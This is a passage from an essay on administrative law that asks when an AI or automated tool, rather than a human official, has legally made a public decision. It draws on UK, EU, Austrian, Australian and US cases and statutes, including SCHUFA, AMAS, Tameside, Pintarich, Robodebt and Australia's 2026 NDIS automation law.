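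In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (December 2026), Huq argues that administrative law already requires public authorities to find out what they need to know before they decide, and that if AI materially influences the decision, this duty includes finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

### The Tameside duty

The duty comes from a dispute about schools, *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, reported in 1977. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools, which do not. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. The education secretary doubted there was time, especially because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. He considered the council's decision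 unreasonable and used a statutory power to order it to carry out the original plan.

Lord Diplock asked whether the minister, in making that order, had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure would be satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers. Lord Diplock concluded that the minister had not adequately informed himself.

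Later courts set a high threshold for finding a breach of this duty. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, about the reburial of King Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate and how far. Under English law's *Wednesbury* standard, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. It is not enough that more inquiries would have been sensible. The missing information must be so central that deciding without it was irrational. However, the Court of Appeal reaffirmed in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information.

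Huq applies this to a tool that recommends results. An authority may know everything about the claimant without knowing whether the score deserves any weight. How much it must find out about the tool depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the tool. An agency that uses software to put files in date order would hardly need to investigate the software, but one that follows a risk score in most refusals might need to know what data the developers trained the system on and how well they tested it, since its reliability depends on such things.

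Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, thinks the duty to inquire should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and questions whether the *Wednesbury* standard is enough. As an alternative, Craig suggests more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can already require more inquiry. If an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become central to a rational decision, so the authority has to find out more even though the court's threshold stays the same.

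The difference would matter most when an agency has some evidence about its tool, but with gaps. An agency that has never tested its tool could lose under either approach. If it has the supplier's accuracy figures but none for people with rare conditions, a court following *Plantagenet Alliance* could well say that further testing was desirable but that a reasonable authority might have stopped there. A court that looked more closely could judge for itself whether the figures were good enough for this group. Judges can adopt Huq's version without changing the law, which is an advantage, but keeping the existing law also leaves agencies a lot of latitude. The reply therefore doesn't answer Craig's concern, at least where a wrong refusal would do serious harm.

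Either version avoids some of the difficulty of proving what an official thought, because a court can check whether the agency has a test report or a contract with the supplier. The duty would also give more weight to ignorance like the *Mehrara* officer's about Chinook's risk indicators. If an officer had relied on an indicator, a British court following Huq could ask whether the department knew enough about the indicators to justify using them. The court need not expect every official to be an expert, since the department could do the testing once and tell its staff the results.

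The Tameside duty is an incomplete replacement for article 22C, though. It does not require an agency to tell a claimant that it used a tool, and someone who does not know about the tool is unlikely to challenge the agency's inquiries into it. The claimant also has to go to court, and winning normally means that the agency must decide again, perhaps with the same result.

### The sample claim on this reading

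On this view, whether the official decided the sample claim depends on what happened in the eight minutes. The official may have had the authority to grant the claim, and the review came at the right time, since the letter went out only after the click. The doubtful points are information and workload. If the medical evidence runs to 40 pages, eight minutes allows 12 seconds a page, leaving no time for the claimant's own account. An official who read only the summary has not taken the relevant data into account as the ICO asks, and the agency would need better evidence than the click to show that the official did more.

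If the official did not look beyond the screen, the refusal would be a solely automated decision in the UK. Because it uses health data, the agency would have to satisfy article 22B as well as provide the four safeguards. Without the claimant's explicit consent, it would need to show that the law required or authorised the decision and that a substantial public interest justified using the data. A statute that says the head of the agency "may" pay support does not obviously authorise a machine to refuse it. The agency may therefore have broken a prohibition on this reading, whereas on the signature reading the official only did the job badly.

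Now suppose the official spent half an hour on the file, read all 40 pages and hesitated because the evidence was mixed. The score was low, and the official refused the claim. This reading treats that as a human decision, so the claimant loses the protection of article 22C. The claimant could still argue under *Tameside* that the agency had no good reason to trust the score. But if the agency had tested the tool properly, that argument would fail too, even if the official would have granted the claim without the score.

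## The view that a tool which largely settles the outcome has decided

The claimant whose official read all 40 pages and then followed the score still has a grievance, because a different score would have produced a different answer. This grievance is the basis for a third reading, the influence reading, under which a tool's output is the decision if the result normally follows it, no matter who signs or how carefully they read.

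The argument for this view is practical. Officials might study every file and still refuse 98 of every 100 claims that the tool marks as weak. A claimant whose prospects depend mostly on the mark needs to know how the tool produced it and to be able to correct the data behind it. Questioning the official would help less, since the official may know nothing about the mark except what it was.

### The SCHUFA judgment

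The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) adopted a version of this reading in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay a loan by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics, and it supplies the score to businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, much as governments say that their officials do.

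The case concerned article 22 of the EU GDPR, which has the same three exceptions as the UK's rule before the reform: contractual necessity, legal authorisation and explicit consent. A law that authorises solely automated decisions must also lay down safeguards. The court read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never objects.

The court then checked three conditions. There had to be a decision, and the court held that this word was broad enough to include a score. The decision had to rest solely on automated processing, which was easy to show because SCHUFA's software produced the score. Finally, the decision had to affect the person significantly, which depended on how lenders used the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" if the score was too low. The CJEU held that producing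 a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way.

The court reached this result by starting with the score, which was produced without human involvement, and asking how much it mattered to the bank. If the court had started with the bank's refusal, a bank employee who considered the application might have kept the refusal from being "solely" automated. Under the court's approach, an employee's involvement matters only if it makes the bank less dependent on the score. The UK's statutory test, by contrast, is whether a human was involved in the decision itself.

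The court counted the score itself as a decision mainly to avoid a gap in protection. When a decision falls under Article 22, the person affected has a right to meaningful information about its logic. If only the refusal counted, OQ could demand that information from the bank, which generally does not have it, but not from SCHUFA, which does. Companies could also avoid the article by having one firm produce the score and another issue the refusal.

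A public agency that buys a tool from a supplier can easily end up in the position of the bank in SCHUFA. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), a study of an AI recruitment tool in a municipality, observes that dividing duties between a tool's provider and its user also divides the information needed to answer people's questions. An agency that builds its own tool cannot say that a supplier holds the information, so the worry about a gap is weaker there. An Austrian court faced that situation two weeks after SCHUFA.

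### The Austrian employment service

In 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing AMAS, a system that estimated how likely a jobseeker was to be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. Its statistical model used ten kinds of information, including age group, sex, education, health impairments and caring duties, to sort people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. The service meant to concentrate support on the middle group. People in the low group would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

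Advisers made the final decision on which group a person belonged to. The service planned to require them to use AMAS from January 2021, but the data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but objected that the guidelines did not bind the service and that an adviser might still rely on the profile alone. A federal court lifted the ban that December, largely because the final decision was the advisers'.

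Austria's top administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, set that ruling aside in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It reasoned that the advisers' final say could not settle the matter, because the bank in SCHUFA had also had the final say. The separation between the profile and the decision it shaped might be only formal. The lower court had found that instructions and training kept advisers from accepting the result unquestioningly. That might show that they did not rely on AMAS alone, but AMAS could still have been decisive. The judges sent the case back for findings on what else the advisers took into account, and to what extent.

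Here one organisation both calculated the score and used it, so the ruling extends the influence reading beyond the three-party situation that had worried the CJEU. The court accepted that the employment statute let the service process this data, including health data, to estimate people's prospects, but found no provision in it authorising automated decisions with the safeguards that Article 22 requires. Without such a provision, a public body has few ways to use an influential score lawfully, because it can seldom rely on a contract or on freely given consent. NEGZ's *Nach SCHUFA und AMS-Algorithmus* (2025), a set of slides from a German e-government network, calls Article 22 a "show-stopper" for AI in public administration.

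On 1 September 2025 the lower court ruled for the employment service and did not stop its system, AMAS. By PPC Land's account, the court found that advisers always interviewed jobseekers before assessing their prospects, and that they were allowed or even obliged to depart from the calculated value. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and offices monitored whether advisers were routinely accepting its results. The court saw no sign that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite these safeguards. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) noted that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal.

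An agency can use a score and still win under this reading if its officials have enough other information and use it. But the court's reasons were mostly about rules, training and controls, which are evidence of how advisers were supposed to use AMAS. Comparing the advisers' final groupings with the tool's would have given better evidence, but this would have been hard by then because the service had deleted everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service's head, Johannes Kopf, put the loss at about €2.5 million and said that the service would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead.

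The wording of Article 22 has not changed since SCHUFA. The European Commission proposed amending it in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the article could change.

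### Preparatory tasks in the EU AI Act

SCHUFA argued in effect that its score was only preparatory, and the CJEU rejected that defence. The EU's AI Act of 2024 accepts that some work is preparatory, but within limits. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system that would otherwise be high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions.

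The exemption covers systems that carry out a narrow procedural task, improve something a human has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The Act's recitals list indexing and searching files and translating documents as examples of preparatory tasks. However, a system on the list that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so a supplier can't avoid the strict duties by arguing that a claimant's risk score merely prepares the official's decision. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a tool that only summarises.

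Article 14 then requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A system with this oversight may still have decided something. The Act uses influence to identify the systems that need oversight, so it assumes that a tool can have both a human overseer and a great deal of influence.

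EU lawmakers have postponed these duties. A deal on 7 May 2026 set fixed dates for them (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*), and the Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). For benefits tools, the date has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One postponed duty, in Article 26(11), requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Until that duty applies, an EU claimant who wants to argue that a score decided their case has to rely mainly on Article 22.

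### Australia's duty to disclose

Australia's privacy law also covers programs that influence a decision, but with much milder consequences. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must disclose the use of any computer program that makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one, if the program uses personal information about a person whose rights or interests the decision could significantly affect. "Substantially" means that the program is a key factor in the human's decision, and "directly" means that it has a direct connection with that decision.

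The OAIC illustrates the test with Microsoft Excel. If a spreadsheet scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, and staff treat the score as a key factor in choosing whose call to take first, the organisation must disclose the spreadsheet's use. The organisation need not do so if the spreadsheet only works out callers' ages from their dates of birth. This is a fair answer to the objection that an influence test would make every spreadsheet a decision-maker, because the test depends on how people use the software.

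In May 2026, the OAIC also asked the public about a hypothetical case close to what many agencies now do. Staff at an aged-care agency use a generative AI chatbot to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend whether each applicant is eligible. Staff always oversee the chatbot and make the final decision. The OAIC left open whether the chatbot meets the law's definition, and asked which factors should count, such as how far staff rely on the output and how likely they are to override it. The chatbot seems to meet the definition, because it recommends an answer to the question that staff have to decide. That recommendation is hard to dismiss as a minor factor unless staff usually make up their minds before seeing it.

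If the program does qualify, the agency may keep using it but must list in its privacy policy the kinds of personal information such programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or substantially assist. An applicant could learn from the policy that the agency uses a program for eligibility decisions, but not what the program recommended in their own case. The OAIC points out that this disclosure duty does not give people a right to contest a decision or request information, or require agencies to notify anyone. By contrast, a Western Australian law that took effect in July 2026 requires the bodies it covers to notify people and let them ask for human intervention.

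A vague threshold does little harm when the consequences are mild. An agency that is unsure whether its tool is a "key factor" can add a few lines to its privacy policy. Similarly, the "principal basis" test in the United States leads to extra precautions. But in the EU, where the threshold is equally vague, an agency that crosses it has broken a prohibition.

Disclosure also works only if agencies do it. In October 2025 the OAIC looked at 23 Australian agencies that had statutory authority to automate decisions and already had to publish information about how they operate. Only 17% had disclosed in that information that they used automation in decision-making.

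### When a tool chooses which files people read

A tool can have the most influence where officials never see its output. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 grant applications. A tool ranks them, officials read the top 200 in full, and the other 800 applicants receive a standard refusal without anyone looking at their files.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants meet the legal conditions, and that the tool places 90 of them in the top 200, the only files the officials read. The officials make no mistakes, awarding 90 grants and refusing 110. They have rejected more than half of the files the tool put forward and been right every time, but the other ten qualified applicants are among the 800 whose files they never read. Evidence about how officials treat the files they read therefore cannot show whether the tool excluded people who qualified.

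A defender of the signature reading could say that the manager who set the cut-off at 200 refused the other 800, but the manager chose only how many people would lose, and the tool determined which ones. Data protection regulators would find no meaningful human involvement in those cases, so their test and the influence reading lead to the same result here. The results could differ if an official skimmed each of the 800 files before signing. The regulators would then have to decide whether the skimming was real consideration, while the influence reading would depend on whether it ever prevented a refusal.

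Sometimes applicants have no refusal to challenge. If the 800 applications sit in a queue until the money runs out, the agency could say it has made no decision about them. Australia's new rules prevent that defence by treating a failure to make a decision as a decision. The OAIC raises a harder case, in which a job site's algorithm favours men when it promotes an engineering vacancy, so a female graduate never sees the advertisement. It asks whether that should count as a decision about her.

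The effect of being left out depends on how the tool is used. If it were choosing 200 of 1,000 taxpayers to audit, the 800 left out would benefit, and the people with a complaint would be those it selected. If officials were going to read all 1,000 files, the ranking would only determine who waits. The wait might matter little for a parking permit but a great deal for a call to the domestic violence hotline.

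Officials could try to remedy this by reading a random sample of the 800. With ten qualifying applicants among them, a sample of 50 would miss all ten slightly more than half the time. A sample of 200 would miss them all only about one time in 18, but it would double the officials' reading. Sampling can show the agency that its tool is leaving out people who qualify, but it helps applicants outside the sample only if the agency then reopens their files.

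### How much influence is enough

The ranking example is easy because the tool settles all 800 cases. Usually a tool's influence is a matter of degree, and the law sets no numerical threshold at which it begins to decide. The CJEU's "draws strongly" could describe a bank that follows the score 99% of the time or one that follows it 80%. A post on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, observed that SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. So the same score might be a decision when one bank uses it but not when another does, and the agency that calculates it may not know which applies.

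Companies have made this complaint in court. In a credit-score case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the appellant asked whether a person's right to information requires an actual automated decision, or whether it is enough that the company might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to one.

Supporters can reply that courts apply standards of degree all the time. Nobody can say exactly how many files a day make an official's workload unreasonable, but 2,000 is clearly too many. Courts can also deal with doubt by assigning the burden of proof. The German regional court LG Bayreuth did so in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), presuming that a business that pays for a credit score is decisively influenced by it unless proven otherwise. A similar presumption would make sense for public agencies. An agency that buys a tool to save its officials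 time presumably expects them to rely on it, and it has the records to show if they don't.

A better objection is that officials can agree with a tool without being influenced by it. Suppose officials who never saw the score would refuse 90 of every 100 low-scoring claims, because most of those claims are weak. Officials who see the score refuse 97. The result now follows the score in "almost all cases", as it did in SCHUFA, but the score has added only seven refusals. It seems odd to say that the tool decided the other 90.

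This shows that a high rate of agreement can't be the whole test. An agency could measure the difference the score makes by having officials decide some claims without it, as the Dutch regulator suggests. Even if the difference were small, the safeguards would still matter. Seven people in every 100 would have lost their claims because of the score, and no one could tell from the files which seven. To reach them, the agency would have to give all 100 an explanation and a chance to contest the score.

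Under Article 22, an agency cannot avoid its duties by blaming its software, because those duties fall on the organisation responsible for the processing. This also answers the worry that treating a tool's output as the decision gives officials an excuse. In SCHUFA, that reading added a responsible party, since the credit agency could no longer shift responsibility to the banks.

### The sample claim on this reading

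Under the influence reading, the office's record matters more than the eight minutes. If officials nearly always refuse when the tool suggests refusal, and would often have decided differently without it, then the tool refused this claim. This would be true even if the official had spent half an hour on the file.

In the EU, the agency would then need the claimant's explicit consent or a law authorising the automated decision, much as it would in the UK if no official had looked at anything beyond the screen. Like the Austrian employment statute, the statute behind this claim probably lets the agency process medical information without authorising an automated decision. The claimant could also demand meaningful information about how the tool had produced its result. In Australia, the agency would have to mention the tool in its privacy policy, but this would give the claimant no new way to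 contest the refusal.

The reading protects the claimant less well if the office's officials often depart from the tool's suggestion. Suppose they do so in a third of cases, but the official handling this claim was undecided and let the score decide it. The score settled the claim just as it would have if nobody had read the file. Yet a court that looked at the office's general practice, as the CJEU looked at the banks', might well find that the office does not draw strongly on the score.

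A legislature could also remove most of the claimant's argument under Article 22 by passing a law that authorises the tool and includes the required safeguards. The score would be just as influential, but the agency would no longer have to deny that influence.

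## The view that a legislature may give decisions to machines openly, and the case against

The main attraction of the fourth reading, the authorisation reading, is that an agency no longer has to deny a tool's influence and can say plainly what the tool does. Its supporters would rather have a law that openly lets a machine refuse claims than an official who clicks "accept" every eight minutes so that the refusal counts as human. Under such a law, the agency can state in its letter that a computer decided, so the claimant knows what to challenge. Elected politicians, who gave the power to an official in the first place, also choose in public which decisions a machine may take.

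Many critics accept that a legislature may openly give machines decisions that need only simple calculation, but they object when a decision calls for judgement. Others hold that when the state refuses someone, it owes them reasons from a person, which no statute can make a machine provide.

### How an authorising provision works

For example, section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a minister's decision to be made by an officer acting under the minister's authority, or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The officer is responsible for running the computer but need not look at the case. The judges in *Carltona* had accepted that civil servants could make decisions on a minister's behalf, and Parliament in effect did the same for computers. The section does not distinguish between calculating a payment and judging whether someone qualifies for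 it.

Germany does draw that line in section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017. An authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement in applying a vague term. A machine could therefore charge a fixed fee but not decide whether someone is reliable enough to hold a licence. The rule covers only fully automated decisions, though, so an authority might try to avoid it by having an official click to approve each one. Whether the rule applies would then depend again on what counts as a human decision.

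Australia has authorised automated decisions piece by piece, and in 2024 the Attorney-General's Department counted "46 instances of primary legislation" that do so. Since 2001, one of them has let the head of the social security department arrange for computers to make decisions. Some provisions only authorise automation, while recent ones usually add safeguards.

OPC tells agencies that a new provision must state which actions a computer may take and identify, by position, the person with ultimate responsibility. That person is usually the minister or the head of the agency, and the law treats the computer's decision as theirs. Provisions often also let an official replace the computer's decision with a better one. The Attorney-General's Department values this as a way to correct errors without an appeal.

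These clauses can interfere with each other. Australians can often ask for merits review, in which another official or a tribunal reconsiders the case and can replace the decision. But a law may bar officials from reviewing their own decisions, and the computer's decisions legally count as the named official's. OPC therefore asks agencies to work out in advance who may review which decisions.

### The tax letter in Pintarich

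*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 Australian Federal Court case, shows what can happen when no person has made a decision and no law treats the computer's output as one. Pintarich owed income tax and interest on it. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter, in a deputy commissioner's name, agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it said included the interest. He paid it. The tax office then told him that he still owed interest. An officer had entered some details into a template and a computer had generated the letter, but nobody had meant to waive the interest.

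The judges held, by two to one, that the letter was not a decision. The majority reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and found only the outward expression here. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automated systems. He thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could disown an apparent decision by pointing to what had or had not gone on in an official's mind.

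The ruling is hard to reconcile with the signature reading, because a letter in the right official's name was not enough. It also creates a risk for anyone who deals with a machine, since the agency may be able to take back what the machine grants, and a refusal may leave no decision to appeal against. An authorising provision removes that risk by treating the result as the named official's, whatever that official was thinking. But the computer in *Pintarich* had only filled in a form letter, with more generous terms than the tax office intended, and had not assessed anything. The case therefore leaves some doubt about how a court would treat a system that had assessed the taxpayer's circumstances.

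### What authorisation does not make lawful

A law that allows a machine to make decisions does not make those decisions correct. Robodebt was unlawful because the scheme lacked evidence for its debts, not because it lacked an authorising provision. The social security law it operated under had allowed computer decisions since 2001.

Robodebt spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, although their benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would have an average income of A$1,000 a fortnight. They would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing. In 2019, in a case brought by a former student, Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared with the government's agreement that the information used could not have satisfied a decision-maker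 that she owed the debt. An official who did the same calculation by hand would also have acted unlawfully.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against South Africa's system for paying a small monthly relief grant to people with almost no income. It held that the government could not accept applications only online, which shut out people without internet access. It also held that the government could not use automated checks of bank accounts and official databases to exclude people under a definition of income so broad that it could include occasional help from relatives. The court also objected to a rule that kept new evidence out of appeals. The government sought to appeal. As in Robodebt, the faults lay mainly in the rules that people had given the software, which applied them to everyone.

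Legislatures usually authorise automation before anyone has written such rules, so much depends on who writes them and who can see them.

### Australia's disability insurance law

In 2026 Australia passed a law that lets computers exercise discretion under the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). The scheme funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities and had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and it became law the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. The automation provisions were to start a week later. The department's summary of the late Senate changes, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the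 NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists none that affect those provisions.

The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) goes through the bill clause by clause. New section 59B lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computer programs to take "administrative action", under the chief executive's oversight. This can include an "evaluative determination", which the law defines as any of three things:

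- "a discretion being exercised"
- "an evaluative judgement being made"
- "a state of mind being formed".

The last phrase matters because many statutes require an official to be "satisfied" of something, and a computer cannot be satisfied in the sense the *Pintarich* majority meant. Section 59B avoids this problem by treating what the program does as the chief executive's action "for all purposes".

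For now the power covers four sections of the NDIS statute. Three deal with claims, payments and maximum prices, and the fourth with the contents of participants' plans. The minister can add sections through an instrument that Parliament may reject. If a new section involves evaluative determinations, the minister must be satisfied that adding it is appropriate. The government is considering adding the age and residency tests for joining the scheme.

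Before a program may make an evaluative determination, the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument". This document lists circumstances that always require the same answer, and those circumstances must be objective enough for a computer to detect. In the memorandum's example, a program could approve a claim for assistive technology if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. Any other claim would go to a person.

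So the law is less radical than its definition suggests. According to the memorandum, "truly discretionary or evaluative circumstances" will stay with people. A program may exercise discretion only where the chief executive has already turned that discretion into a rule. The difficulty arises when a case fits the rule but is unusual. This hardly matters if the rule approves cheap walking frames. But if the rule refuses late claims, the program may refuse a participant who was in hospital before anyone has heard why the claim was late. Courts would normally regard such rigidity as fettering discretion, but a legislature can permit it.

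### The government's reasons and the critics'

The government's main reason is the volume of claims. The agency processes more than 660,000 a day, many already with the help of computers. At one minute per claim, this would occupy 1,375 officials for a full eight-hour day, and a minute would seldom be enough for more than a formality. For claims like these, the authorisation reading is persuasive. The law also requires the agency to publish each standard operating procedure a week before issuing it, to list on its website the provisions it has automated, and to tell people when a program has taken an action that they must be notified of. The chief executive can replace a decision with a better one, backdated to the original, and people keep their existing rights of review.

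Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute, made the fullest case against the bill in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*. They say the bill's breadth is, as far as they know, unprecedented in Australian law, that the minister could in theory automate the whole scheme, and that the bill must not be a "blank cheque". They argue that discretion exists to prevent the unfair results that rigid rules produce, especially for people with disabilities, whose needs seldom fit standard categories. They would generally prohibit automating discretion, except where it clearly benefits the person affected.

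Existing provisions can be broad too. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953*, as published in the public legal database AustLII, lets the minister use computer programs for any administrative step the minister is responsible for under that part of the Act. Such wording might already cover discretion, but a court could doubt that a legislature meant to hand over judgement if it did not say so. The NDIS law removes that doubt by saying so openly, which counts in its favour on the authorisation reading.

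The critics' practical objections are harder to answer. Only the chief executive may substitute a decision under the new power, and this can't be delegated to staff. If the programs got one in 1,000 of their 660,000 daily actions wrong, one person would have 660 to correct each day. Brennan and colleagues add that nothing obliges the chief executive to consider a request. The government restricted the power to the chief executive to make one senior person accountable, but nobody can know much about any one of 660,000 actions a day. Participants can still complain or use whatever review rights they have. The researchers also feared that the chief executive could not review an automated decision, because the law treats the chief executive as having made it. The revised memorandum answers that concern, since section 59B expressly allows such a review.

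The chief executive must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that a program does only what the law allows. Failure to do so does not by itself make the program's actions invalid. The government says that without this clause, thousands of decisions a day could be in doubt, and that people can still go to court. But the clause means that a participant must find a legal error in their own case, and cannot win simply by showing that the agency never tested the program.

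Another problem is that an agency could leave a very influential tool outside the new duties to notify and publish, because those duties apply only to programs that run under a section 59B arrangement. A note in the law preserves the position that an agency generally needs no statutory authority for a program that only assists an official, and the memorandum gives recommending an outcome as an example of such help.

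Brennan and colleagues point to plans for a new assessment tool called I-CAN. Staff would interview the participant, and the tool would generate a budget that staff could not change, though they could request a new assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said this was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. If the plans go ahead in that form, the agency will be relying on a person who decides in name only, which a provision authorising machine decisions is supposed to make unnecessary.

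### The Chaney bill

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian Parliament, introduced a bill to set common rules for automated decisions in all federal agencies. According to her summary, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would provide transparency about where agencies automate decisions, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a fast right of review. She introduced it partly because assessors had been unable to override the results of an aged care tool.

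Chaney's bill and the NDIS law both allow automation but set different conditions for it. In the speech reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she agreed that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently, and leave officials more time for complex ones. But the NDIS law does not require a person to see a case before a program acts, even when the decision seriously affects someone. Chaney would require human oversight of any high-risk decision. How much that requirement covered would depend on how broadly agencies and courts interpreted "high-risk".

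The bill would also carry out two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, which in 2023 called for a consistent legal framework and a body to monitor automated decisions. The government has asked the Attorney-General to lead work on its own framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Bills from independent members rarely pass without government support, so Chaney's may do more to pressure the government than to replace its framework.

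### Whether people decide better

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, of the University of Pennsylvania, has made the best-known argument that existing law can accommodate automated decisions. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), he and David Lehr argued that US agencies could use machine learning within the ordinary limits of constitutional and administrative law, as long as people set the system's goals and supervise it. One of those limits is due process. Under a test from a 1976 case about disability benefits, US courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, how far more safeguards would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. The test does not require a human decision-maker, and a system that makes fewer mistakes fares better under it.

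In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Alicia Lai took the comparison further by describing human decision-making as a kind of algorithm, one that suffers from fatigue, prejudice and the failings of groups. They argued that an agency should therefore ask whether a digital system would do better than its present staff, not whether the system is free of error.

There is evidence that staff make mistakes. The Attorney-General's Department cites a 2004 Australian report that attributed mistakes to complicated and frequently amended laws, high staff turnover and pressure of work. Brennan and colleagues report that when people took NDIS decisions to a tribunal in 2024–25, the decision changed in 73% of cases. People are more likely to appeal against bad decisions, so this figure can't be applied to all decisions, but it is still hard to conclude from it that the existing process was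 reliable.

Automated calculation does not guarantee accuracy either. The same researchers cite an audit of the system that calculates Australian age pensions. The audit estimated underpayments of A$1.33 billion and overpayments of A$3.67 billion over three years, though some of these errors may have come from wrong information about pensioners. OPC warns that automated systems can make many inaccurate decisions in a short time. But correcting one rule can fix every later case, whereas an agency has to retrain its officials one by one.

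The comparison works best where there is a right answer. Anyone can check whether a claim arrived within 90 days, so an agency can count the errors that people and programs make and choose whichever makes fewer. An error is much harder to define when a statute says that an official "may" pay. The Attorney-General's Department describes how a system might learn from past decisions what counts as a "charitable purpose". Such a system could match those decisions very closely and repeat whatever was wrong with them. To show that it did better than officials, the agency would first need a standard of a good decision that didn't come from those past decisions, and people would have to supply it.

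### Whether the reasons have to be a person's

A stronger objection would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes. On this view, the state owes a person it refuses more than a correct result. Someone must weigh what the person said, reach a conclusion for reasons and be prepared to defend those reasons. Bateman similarly argues that public law attributes statutory power to a responsible human being. A provision that treats a program's output as the chief executive's decision names a person as the decision-maker, but that person had no reasons for refusing the particular claim.

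The objection is weaker when a program applies a published rule. If the program rejects a claim because it arrived on day 95 and the limit is 90 days, the reason is in the rule, and the person who chose the rule can defend it. But an AI system may predict that a claim is weak without having such a reason. Generative AI can make this worse by writing persuasive reasons for a conclusion that nobody reached by thinking about the case.

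In 2024 the news site Gizmodo reported that Nevada's employment department had hired Google to build a system for unemployment appeals. The system would analyse a hearing's transcript and evidence and draft a ruling, which a human referee would check before issuing. Officials hoped to cut the writing time from hours to minutes and give claimants faster answers. The director said that no ruling would go out without human review.

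Delay harms people waiting for unemployment pay, and judges have long let clerks write first drafts. But a judge can tell the clerk the outcome before drafting starts, or question the clerk afterwards. In Nevada the referee would get an outcome and its reasons together from the AI system. Someone who writes a ruling also has to put the evidence in order, and may find that it does not support the expected conclusion. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the system would save as much time as the state wanted only if the review was very cursory.

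Mistakes at this stage can be hard to undo because Nevada's courts generally must accept the findings of fact from an unemployment appeal if evidence supports them. If the draft's findings follow the employer's account rather than the worker's and the referee leaves them unchanged, a court will probably not reconsider whom to believe.

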